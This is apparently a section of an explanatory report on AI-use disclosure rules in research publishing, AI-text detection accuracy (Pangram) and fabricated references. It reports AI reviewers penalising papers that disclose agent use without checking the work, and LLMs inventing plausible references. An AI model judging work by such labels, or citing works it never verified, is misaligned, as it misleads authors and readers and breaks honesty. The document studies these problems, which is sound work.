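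Vague wording makes a disclosure much less useful. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI-use statements in 160 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. Some authors wrote that they had used AI to "assist with writing this paper", which could mean correcting the grammar or helping with the research. Others mentioned "data generation" without identifying the data. Several wrote that AI had "helped" run experiments, which would be true even if it had run nearly all of them.

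### What conferences and publishers require

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of an LLM. Its rule for 2027, the *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, is more specific. Every paper must have a section on AI use, which does not count towards the page limit, and authors must give some of the same information in the submission form. ICLR requires disclosure for some tasks, including proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods, translating and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosure for others, including drafting parts of the paper, improving its readability, and creating or editing code.

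Whoever writes up the flattery study might not know which list applies, because a scoring program is code but also implements the method. Neither list mentions running experiments, which is much of what a research agent does.

ICLR's sample disclosure closely matches one that Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) proposed in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*. They asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI's help with 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while code scored 2.96 and finding relevant literature 2.46. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by nearly as much when a person did most of it and checked the AI closely. ICLR sorts tasks into lists without considering how closely a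 person supervises the AI.

NeurIPS (2026) asks for less disclosure. Authors in its main track must describe their use of agents or LLMs if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method, but they need not mention editing or basic help with code. NeurIPS was much stricter about writing in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It required these papers to be substantially human-written and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes.

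Kim and colleagues studied two ICML 2026 rules on LLMs, both of which applied to reviewers. In *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, Huang, Mairal and colleagues have announced the next call for papers, with a deadline of January 22. A rule can change completely in a year, as ICLR's did, so authors should read each new call.

Publishers are also revising their rules. In September 2026, Oxford University Press (OUP) told book and journal authors to disclose any significant use of AI and to verify what it produces. The medical journal JAMA updated its guidance in August. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), JAMA now requires specific disclosures in the acknowledgements and bars authors from using AI to generate references or opinion pieces. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge,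 2026), published on December 2, explains how the publisher PLOS recently changed its policies on using and disclosing AI. De Bie, an editor of a Springer journal, reports in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026) that Springer plans to make AI statements compulsory for new submissions by the end of the year.

Medical publishers' policies differ on whether authors should disclose AI help with prose. JMIR Publications advises authors to disclose whenever they are in doubt, whereas the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC) does not require them to disclose AI that only helped with writing.

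| Venue | AI that helps with the text | AI that does part of the research |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Disclosure recommended, but required for translation | Disclosure required for a list of tasks |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | No disclosure needed for editing | Description required if the use is important, original or non-standard |
| OUP | Disclosure of significant use | Disclosure of significant use |
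| JMIR | Disclosure when in doubt | Description in the methods section if AI is a core part of the study |
| JACC | No disclosure needed | Description in the methods section |

Many researchers find such rules confusing. In an OUP survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unclear about what they should disclose, although support for disclosure was strong (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). Only 36% kept records of their AI use while doing research, so many of the others would have to reconstruct it from memory. One respondent tried to make their AI use "undetectable" because they did not know what to disclose.

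Authors who do disclose their use of AI often leave out what readers most want to know. In the survey by Mohapatra and Pruthi, 71% of researchers expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work. Only 23% of the disclosures in ICLR 2026 submissions included a statement of responsibility, as did 2% of those at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Nearly all the ICLR disclosures mentioned editing, perhaps because it is the most common use, but researchers consider it one of the least important uses to report. One disclosure appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It was thorough and included a statement of responsibility, but it can hardly have described how 95 unrelated papers were produced. An AI-text detector classified the disclosure as AI-generated.

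Where no rule applies, many authors disclose nothing. De Bie checked 152 mathematics preprints posted during one week in September 2026. Of these, 55.9% had no AI statement, and in 34.9% the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself. De Bie then wrote to every paper's authors, and several of the 33 who had replied by October promised to add a statement.

### For and against compulsory disclosure

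In *On AI Disclosures*, William Kretschmer (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences urgently need to require detailed disclosures of AI use. He draws on his experience of helping to select papers for SODA 2027, a top conference on algorithms, where at least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were obvious slop, but the rest were harder to spot. One got good scores from experts who read its polished opening pages and did not notice that the later proofs had no substance. Another came from authors who admitted that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether an AI-written paper could get past the referees, and they planned to train their system on the referees' comments.

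SODA already required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer considers that rule too vague to have been useful, since authors who broke it rarely faced discipline and few honest authors gave enough detail. A more exact rule would probably get honest authors to give enough detail. It would do less to get rule-breakers disciplined, because authors willing to submit a paper they have not read may also be willing to lie about it.

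Tiffany Leung (2026) makes a different case for disclosure in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, written for JMIR. Leung compares disclosing AI use to disclosing a conflict of interest. If authors specify what the AI did, where they used it and who verified the results, reviewers can spend their limited time on the science. AI that generated, processed or analysed data belongs in the methods section, like any other instrument. Even if some authors lie, reviewers still save time on the honest papers. The argument assumes that reviewers will use a disclosure to decide what to check, and not simply mark the paper down.

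Harlan Krumholz, JACC's editor-in-chief, explained in an editorial why the journal does not require disclosure. In *The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era*, Cademartiri (2026) says the journal treats AI used for writing as a tool and AI used for research as a method that authors must report. Cademartiri, a specialist in heart imaging, agrees with this position. He thinks it is becoming almost impossible to distinguish consistently between minor editing and substantial rewriting, and that a fabricated reference is equally false whether a chatbot or a researcher invented it. Disclosure can also be unfair to researchers who need AI to write good English, since native speakers can do so without declaring anything.

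Stephen Turner, who teaches at the University of Virginia, adds in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* (2026) that nobody can enforce such rules. A detector may flag a passage, but it cannot establish whether an author got the argument from an LLM and then wrote every sentence alone. Turner therefore expects the burden to fall on honest authors, who have to explain themselves while dishonest ones don't disclose. Even authors who truthfully deny using AI may be suspected of lying. He also expects the rules to look silly eventually, as a 1990s declaration of spellchecking would now. Turner still requires his own students to disclose AI use, but he is increasingly unsure how much he learns from the disclosures.

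The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest, since Leung and Krumholz would both want the flattery study's methods section to mention the agent that wrote the scoring code. Turner's point about enforcement is also weaker here, because a journal can ask to see an agent's code and logs, whereas a chat about how to phrase a paragraph may leave no evidence.

Their real disagreement is about prose, which can be hard to separate from research in a safety paper. Suppose an LLM drafts the discussion section and adds that the chatbot probably flatters because its training rewarded agreement. Under JACC's distinction, the author could call this help with writing. But the LLM has interpreted the result, and a reader might rely on that interpretation when deciding how to fix the chatbot. A rule that exempts writing needs to explicitly exclude new claims.

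### Effects on trust and scores

Experiments on general readers mostly support Turner's fear that disclosure invites suspicion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants. Participants placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI because they saw the work as less legitimate, and this happened whether or not they had already suspected AI use. In another study, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when the label read "AI-generated" instead of "human-created".

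The size of the penalty depends on what people think the AI did. Research that Leysen and colleagues review suggests that readers rate AI-generated writing lower than AI-edited writing, and that the label "AI-generated" lowers ratings mainly when people take it to mean full automation. A precise disclosure could therefore lead to a smaller penalty than a vague one.

Scientists may also react differently from the general public. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed abstracts of machine-learning papers to 69 readers with relevant expertise. Each abstract had three versions: the authors' original, a rewrite by an LLM, and one that the LLM wrote from the full paper. The researchers told some readers who had written each version and asked the others to guess. Those who guessed were confident but not reliably correct. Readers rated the rewritten abstracts highest and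 the fully LLM-written ones lowest. According to Leysen and colleagues, readers who were told who wrote the abstracts rated all three versions higher than those who had to guess.

This is encouraging, but asking readers to guess makes them consider that AI may have been used. The experiment therefore compares disclosure with open suspicion, whereas an author who conceals AI use usually hopes that readers will not think about it. Rating an abstract also matters much less than deciding to accept a paper.

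Leysen and colleagues know of no test of whether a disclosure alone changes a human reviewer's score. They tested AI reviewers instead. In 150 of the ICLR 2027 submissions, they replaced only the AI-use section, with statements ranging from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews, scoring the papers on a scale from 0 to 10.

Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to scores, with average changes between −0.07 and +0.13 points. Three of the six reviewers scored papers significantly lower when the disclosure said that an agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text while the authors reviewed each step. Gemini 4 Argon took off 0.48 points when it gave only a rating and 0.32 when it wrote a review first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took off 0.19 and 0.13. All six reviewers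 gave lower scores to papers said to be written entirely by AI, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points.

Losing half a point can change whether a paper near the borderline is accepted. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer ranked the papers and the top 27.4% were accepted, as at ICLR 2026. They then added a disclosure of the agent to one accepted paper at a time. They subtracted the papers that would have been rejected on a second reading anyway, because AI reviewers are inconsistent. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, disclosure caused a further 8 to 18% of the accepted papers to be rejected.

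The harm from disclosure also depended on how finely the reviewer scored. One of the six reviewers, a model called Jev, gives a probability for each of the six possible ratings. Disclosure removed 13% of the accepted papers when the conference used Jev's most likely rating, and 77% when it used the probability-weighted average. The averages were close together, so even a small drop moved a paper below many others.

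The experiment tested only one wording for each level of AI use, and the statement about the agent was blunter than most real ones. Real conferences also combine several reviews with a human decision. Still, the papers were otherwise identical, so the experiment shows that an AI reviewer may penalise a disclosure without checking anything about the work.

### When honesty costs more than silence

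In OUP's survey, 44% of researchers worried that disclosing AI use would harm how others saw their work. Individual authors can seldom find out whether it does, because peer review involves so much chance. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, two committees judged the same 882 papers, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. An author whose paper is rejected cannot tell whether the disclosure was to blame, so the fear persists even where disclosure carries no penalty.

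Concealment appears to be common. Leysen and colleagues cite a finding by He and Bu that in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one whose authors disclosed it. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports evidence that authors were trying to hide their use of LLMs, and calls for compulsory disclosure.

A simple calculation shows why a compulsory rule might not be enough. Suppose that disclosing an agent's work gives an otherwise acceptable paper a 16% chance of rejection, as it did with Argon's ratings in the simulation. An author who conceals the agent loses the paper only if the conference finds out, which has probability *q*. The expected losses are then

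disclosing: 0.16 papers; concealing: *q* papers

An author who cares only about acceptance does better by concealing AI use unless the chance of discovery, *q*, exceeds 16%. If the conference also bans offenders, and they lose two more papers to the ban, the expected loss from concealing is 3*q* papers and the threshold falls to about 5%. Most authors have other reasons to be honest. But if honest authors lose 16 of every 100 acceptable papers and those who conceal lose almost none, concealed AI use will slowly become more common in published papers, and younger researchers will learn from those papers what succeeds.

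A conference could remove the penalty by withholding the disclosure from reviewers. Leysen and colleagues suggest this for AI reviewers and compare it to hiding authors' names. Mohapatra and Pruthi would hide disclosures of language help during review, because these can reveal that an author is not a native speaker. But reviewers would then lose the guidance Leung wants to give them. A conference could keep most of both benefits by asking reviewers for a first score, then showing them the disclosure and asking what they would like to check.

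Universal disclosure would also help, because the ranking stays the same if reviewers mark every paper down by the same amount. ICLR's compulsory section is a step towards this, and Leysen and colleagues read 160 statements and found none in which authors claimed to have used no AI. However, reviewers penalise some papers more than others, and only 24 of the 160 statements reported an agent doing research largely on its own, so authors who disclose such work still stand out.

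Another approach is to make concealment riskier. ICLR's sample disclosure includes a sentence listing the tasks for which the authors did not use AI. Authors who sign a false denial would find it harder to claim confusion than those who simply didn't mention an agent. Conferences could then ask a random sample of authors for their logs. The records that Luo and colleagues want for finding errors would also show which tasks the AI did.

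Better record-keeping would make honest disclosure easier. CTAN's *mathAIdisclose*, a free add-on for the typesetting system LaTeX, lets mathematicians attach a disclosure to a particular lemma or theorem as they write. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that a disclosure can also protect its author. If a detector wrongly flags a paper for breaking the rules, the author can point to a statement made before anyone complained.

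### Disclosure and credit

ICLR based its 2026 rule on a principle in its code of ethics that "all contributions to the research must be acknowledged". But a dispute in biology that autumn showed that acknowledging an AI's contribution does not settle who deserves credit for the idea.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided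 the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

The dispute was over whether Anthropic had overstated the AI's part in the discovery, and whether another group had made it first. Nobody accused Anthropic of hiding its use of AI. An AI company benefits if its agents appear to have made a discovery alone, so it has an incentive to overstate the AI's part, whereas a conference author has an incentive to understate it. A disclosure for such work should therefore be as exact about what people did as about what the AI did, including who chose where to search and what they told the agents. Outsiders would also need provenance, such as dated records of both projects, to settle which group was first.

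Similar disputes could easily arise in alignment research. Many safety researchers discuss unpublished ideas with models made by companies that also do alignment research. If a company's agents later proposed the same idea, a disclosure naming the model would not show whether the agents had found it independently.

### A disclosure for an AI safety paper

Safety organisations already report AI's role in their research when they study AI or use it as a tool. Anthropic did this for its August agents, and OpenAI did it for the model that monitored GPT-6 Astra. Ryan Greenblatt also disclosed that Claude helped with the prose of his post on misaligned models.

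A company's account of how much of its work AI does can also be a safety claim, because that amount could affect how soon more dangerous models arrive. METR criticized Anthropic's August risk report over such an account.

Short disclosures often leave out how people checked the AI's work. In their own paper, Leysen and colleagues disclose that Claude Opus 5.5 helped design the experiments, wrote the code, assisted with the analysis, searched the literature and drafted the text, and that the authors "reviewed every step". This is franker than most, but a reader cannot tell whether reviewing the code meant reading it, running it or testing it. For the flattery study, with some invented details, a fuller disclosure might read:

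> An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the scoring code, put all 500 questions to the chatbot in both forms, and drafted the methods section. It also suggested one of the two explanations we discuss. We chose the research question and wrote the rest of the paper, using the same model to correct our grammar. A server error spoiled part of the first run, so the agent repeated the experiment, and we report the second run. R.O. read all the scoring code and scored 100 of the 400 relevant replies by hand. R.O. disagreed with the code on two of them, corrected the rule that caused both errors, and rescored all 400. We did not check the 100 questions for which the code marked the chatbot's answer to the plain form as wrong. A.M. read every work we cite. The agent and the chatbot come from different companies. No AI company funded this work or gave us early access to a model. R.O. is responsible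 for the code and figures, and A.M. for the text. We have published the code and the complete logs of both runs.

The sentence about unchecked questions shows reviewers where an error is most likely to remain. Naming the companies matters more in AI safety than in most fields, because an agent built on the same model as the chatbot might misjudge the same replies. De Bie recommends always disclosing money or priority access from AI companies, which could give safety researchers a reason to go easy on a model. The logs let outsiders check whether the authors discarded the first run because of a server error and not because of its result.

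## How well machine-written text can be detected

LessWrong and the EA Forum use Pangram, a commercial detector that classifies the text itself and so doesn't depend on authors to disclose AI use honestly. A flag can get a post rejected, so it matters how often Pangram flags text written entirely by a person.

### What the classifier learns

Pangram is a trained classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company built an early version. The company started with about 28 million human-written documents, all from 2021 or earlier, including reviews, books, scientific papers and student essays. For each human text in the training set, an LLM wrote a "mirror", a new text on the same subject and of about the same length.

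The mirrors stop the classifier from relying on differences unrelated to authorship, such as topic. If all the human examples were restaurant reviews and all the AI examples were essays about climate change, the classifier could get a perfect score just by identifying the topic.

The two texts in most of these pairs were easy to tell apart, and beyond about 40,000 examples of each kind of text, adding more at random hardly helped. So Emi and Spero ran the partly trained classifier on the rest of the human documents, had LLMs write mirrors of the ones it wrongly flagged as AI-written, and trained it again with both the flagged documents and their mirrors. After that, the share of human documents kept out of training that it wrongly flagged fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

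The classifier in *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) returns a score between 0 and 1. A score up to 0.25 means human, 0.25 to 0.5 lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 moderately AI-assisted, and anything higher AI. A score of 0.6 is therefore an estimate of how much AI contributed to the wording, not a 60% chance that an AI wrote the text.

Whoever uses the detector has to decide which scores to act on. A higher threshold leads to fewer false accusations but misses more AI text. For example, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that the detectors Pangram and GPTZero very rarely applied the label "AI" to university application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, but that Pangram made mistakes much more often when "mixed" labels also counted as AI use.

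### Error rates and the base rate

The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags. The false-negative rate, *m*, is the share of AI-written texts that it misses. A moderator looking at a flagged post needs to know something else, which is how many of the detector's flags are correct. That also depends on the base rate, *b*, the share of all the texts that are AI-written:

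share of flags that are correct = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The top line is the number of AI texts the detector flags, and the bottom line adds the human texts it flags by mistake. The table shows the results for a detector that misses 10% of AI text.

| False-positive rate | 1% of texts are AI-written | 10% are AI-written | 50% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% of flags correct | 50% | 90% |
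| 1% | 48% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.02% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.98% |

The false-positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags, is easily confused with the chance that a flagged text is human-written. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026), written by the moderator of a romance-book community, took a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human-written. If 1% of the community's texts were AI-written and the detector missed a tenth of them, that chance would be about 1 in 90.

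In the company's own tests, Pangram's current detector wrongly flagged roughly one in 24,000 human documents (0.0041%) and missed 0.34% of machine-written ones (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 4 Technical Report*). But a company can choose its own test material, and forum posts may be harder to judge.

### The test on LessWrong's own posts

Ruby, whose figures on flagged posts appeared earlier, ran Pangram on LessWrong's archive in mid-November 2026, partly to win a bounty for finding an error it made. Ruby therefore picked 1,226 passages that seemed likely to be flagged, all written before 2020. Pangram flagged none of them as AI-written or AI-assisted.

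If a detector flags none of 1,226 human-written passages, its false-positive rate is below about 0.24% with 95% confidence, but may not be zero. For a true rate of *f*, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − *f*)¹²²⁶, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 0.24%.

Pangram flagged 6% of the established users' posts that Ruby sampled from 2026, so it would flag about 60 of every 1,000. Even if people had written all 1,000, a false-positive rate of 0.24% would produce only 2.4 false flags, so at most about 4% of the flags would be false:

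0.24% / 6% = 4%

The same calculation gives at most about 0.3% for new users, whose flag rate is 74%. Flag rates were lower in 2024, at 16% for new users and 3% for established ones, so the limits are 1.5% and 8%. Flags on established users deserve less confidence because they are rarer, even though the detector is the same.

The 4% is approximate. Six per cent of Ruby's 80 sampled posts is only five, and a sample that small is consistent with a true flag rate anywhere from about 2% to 14%. If the true rate is 2%, as many as 12% of the flags on established users could be false.

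The calculation also assumes that Pangram performs the same on whole posts from 2026 as on passages from before 2020. The passages had a median length of 320 words, and many posts are much longer. People's prose may have changed too, since anyone who reads chatbot text every day could pick up its phrases. The 1,226 passages also came from only 658 authors, so they are not fully independent. Ruby chose difficult passages, though, and ordinary ones should produce fewer false flags. Pangram also flagged none of 631 passages from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of them written before ChatGPT.

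### Independent tests of false accusations

Other researchers have found similarly few false positives. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 passages by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages, about one in ten of the fiction tested. A low error rate for one detector is therefore weak evidence about another.

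In Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should have contained little or no AI text. In the most recent test, from December, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues found no false flags in 9,687 English documents (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026), though one of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.

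The last column of the table applies the calculation from Ruby's test to each result.

| Test | Pangram version | Human texts | Flagged | Highest likely false-positive rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 495 | 0 | 0.60% |
| Ruby | Not stated | 1,226 | 0 | 0.24% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.09% |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 4 | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

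These tests mostly use old texts, so that researchers can be sure people wrote them. But Pangram was trained on millions of old texts, so it may label some of the test material correctly only because that material was in its training data. VeryFinePrint checked for this by scanning 45 old printed books. Pangram labelled one of the 8,029 segments as AI and three as AI-assisted, which suggests that memorisation does not explain much of its success. The tests still cannot measure errors on text that people write now, because nobody can verify who wrote most of it.

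A low false-positive rate also doesn't help a writer whose text is wrongly flagged. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) says a reader accused him of using AI in an essay. Pangram rated a section of about 300 words as 100% AI with high confidence. When deBoer submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence. Outsiders can't check his statement that he never uses an LLM to write or edit, but the two verdicts can't both be right. Moderators should therefore be wary of a flag on an excerpt, especially if an accuser chose the excerpt.

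### Writers who are not native speakers

Emi and Spero cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that commercial detectors were consistently biased against people writing in a second language. The study used 91 essays from an English proficiency test. The detector Pangram flagged none of them in 2024, and Masrour and colleagues report the same for version 3.3. But no flags in 91 essays is consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 3.2%, and the essays are a public benchmark that every detector company knows about.

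In Emi and Spero's larger and more informative tests, Pangram flagged as machine-written none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and about five (0.09%) of 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. These are the company's own results, and they don't cover research papers.

Timi Olagunju argued in the *Pan African Review* that detectors are biased against African writers because schools encourage them to write careful, grammatical English. If so, Pangram should also flag the journal's older articles. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports that the blogger Cremieux responded by testing 150 articles from before 2024, and Pangram flagged none. The share of articles flagged rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. This is good evidence against a large bias, though zero flags in 150 articles is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to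 2%.

Detectors also work less well in languages other than English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught only 71% of the AI text in a set of non-English examples.

### New models and missed text

Missing machine-written text is a bigger problem for detectors than wrongly flagging human text. In Epoch AI's test, all three detectors caught nearly everything that current models wrote from a simple prompt. They missed 10% to 18% of passages the models wrote in a less generic style, and about a quarter or more of the scientific passages.

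The miss rate also depends heavily on which model wrote the text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite PNAS abstracts, then ran Pangram on 400 rewrites from each. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the 23, from Meta. In general, though, newer models' rewrites were not harder to detect.

To find out why, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors. A detector trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while one trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4%. Detectors did worst on new models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. So a detector can work well for years and then fail when one new model comes out.

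Retraining helps, but it brings back the trade-off between missing machine-written text and falsely flagging human text. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and counted a text as machine-written if any detector flagged it. This missed only 1.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but falsely flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models missed 33.8% but falsely flagged only 0.8%.

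Pangram's maker has since retired the version tested in that study. Desai and colleagues report that version 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. This result does not show that the problem with Muse-Glimmer is fixed, because writing a text from scratch is a different task from rewriting a human abstract.

General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text too. In the same experiment, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents. It had no special training for detection and was only prompted to say who had written the text. On a smaller sample, models' accuracy at judging whether prose was AI-written rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Models can also quote the passages behind a verdict, so an accused author can respond to specific evidence.

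The share of LessWrong posts that Pangram flags is probably lower than the share written by AI, because Pangram misses some. If it missed a third of AI-written posts, a flag rate of 6% among established users would mean that about 9% of their posts were AI-written.

### Lightly edited text

Many authors write a draft and ask an LLM to tidy it, so the text is partly human and partly AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 after an LLM had lightly edited them, and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%, but some of those abstracts may have contained AI text before the experiment.

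Other methods miss more AI-edited text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that a test based on measurable features of style classed 31.9% of AI-edited texts as human. Some individual words are stronger evidence of AI editing, such as "notably", which was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in human ones.

Whether flagging an edited text is an error depends on the rule being enforced. If a non-native speaker writes up the flattery study and has an LLM correct the grammar, a flag is correct under a total ban on LLMs. But LessWrong exempts light editing, so a rejection there would be a mistake even though the detector had correctly found signs of AI. The false-positive rates above don't include such cases, because those tests used text written without AI. The 4% limit for established users doesn't include them either.

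Researchers also disagree about how much AI editing a human text can have before it no longer counts as human-written. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through an LLM as AI prose, and in one of their datasets the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. Desai and colleagues left Pangram out of that part of their comparison because the two definitions conflict. A forum has the same problem if its rule and its detector use different thresholds.

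### What a flag cannot show

A detector like Pangram classifies text by its wording. The programmer Armin Ronacher notes that people who use an LLM as a writing assistant often find that posts they don't consider fully AI-written are rated 100% AI, though he accepts in *Interpreting Pangram* (2026) that the detector's false-positive rate is low. If an author supplied every idea in a post and an LLM wrote every sentence, that rating is correct about the sentences but doesn't show where the ideas came from.

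The reverse case matters more for automated research. If a person writes up an agent's study in their own words, Pangram would probably label the text as human-written. Some tools try to detect whether the ideas came from an AI. Desai and colleagues tested several on stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as an AI's 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time, and results for story plots may not carry over to research hypotheses. The agent's logs would be much better evidence of who proposed what.

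A detector also cannot show whether anyone checked the claims. The flattery study's 15% figure could be wrong whether a person or a model wrote the report. Emi and Spero themselves warn that AI detection is not a reliable way to judge whether a text is true, and they advise readers to check a text's sources regardless of who wrote it.

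## Fabricated references and penalties for unchecked papers

Some papers contain clear evidence that nobody checked them. A reader can find out whether a reference in the flattery study exists with a search engine and a few minutes. If it does not exist, the authors have cited a work they cannot have read. Since May 2026, such evidence can get an author banned for a year from arXiv, the main site where researchers in AI, mathematics and physics post papers before peer review.

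### How an LLM invents a reference

An LLM writes a reference as it writes anything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. The reference to a famous paper may appear thousands of times in its training data, and the LLM may be able to reproduce it. For a lesser-known paper, it has mostly learned patterns, such as which researchers publish together, which words appear in their titles and how a journal numbers its volumes. A reference that follows these patterns looks right even if the paper doesn't exist, and an LLM without a search tool can't check.

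*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) examines a reference to a psychology article that doesn't exist, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions". The first author listed does study that subject, and the other two have published with her. The journal is real, and the volume number and pages are plausible for the year. The DOI, the permanent identifier that should link to the article, begins like others from that journal but leads nowhere.

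Naddaf and Quill also describe an experiment in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote six reviews of mental-health research. Nearly 20% of its 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from newer tools that search a database before writing. He found that these tools almost never invent a reference, because ordinary code checks each citation against a real record. These tools still sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support.

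### What a fake reference is evidence of

A fake reference is strong evidence that nobody checked the final reference list, because even a quick search would have exposed it. The authors may still have read the literature, since an LLM asked to format a sound list can reword titles or add entries without their noticing. Translation tools can introduce similar errors.

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found that a dental journal had published a garbled reference to one of his preprints, listing it as an article in *Nature*. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to help find references, had "independently reviewed and verified" them all, and that this one had slipped in during drafting. He said the error did not affect the paper's conclusions. The journal corrected it.

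A fake reference is much weaker evidence about the experiment. The flattery study could cite a nonexistent paper in its introduction and still have put all 500 questions to the chatbot correctly, just as it could have a bug in its scoring code despite a perfect reference list. But in a literature review the references are the data, so inventing them directly undermines the findings. Research-ethics specialists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini propose treating such cases as research misconduct.

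Fake references tend to appear alongside other faults. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found fake references 4.5 times as often as in accepted ones, even though the moderators do not systematically check reference lists. A fake reference is therefore a good reason to check the code and logs, but not a substitute for checking them.

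### How common fake references are

Zhao and colleagues also made one of the largest counts of fabricated references, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched scholarly databases for each title, used an LLM to discard items that were not academic works, and looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure journals, so they measured how many titles were missing before LLMs came into wide use and counted only the increase since then as fabricated.

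By August 2025, that increase had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology site bioRxiv, 0.27% in a sample of medical and biological journal articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, a site for social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that these collections gained 146,932 fake references in 2025. The arXiv papers they studied had about 30 references each, so 0.39% means about one fake reference for every eight or nine papers. The true number is probably higher, because a real title with the wrong authors would pass their test.

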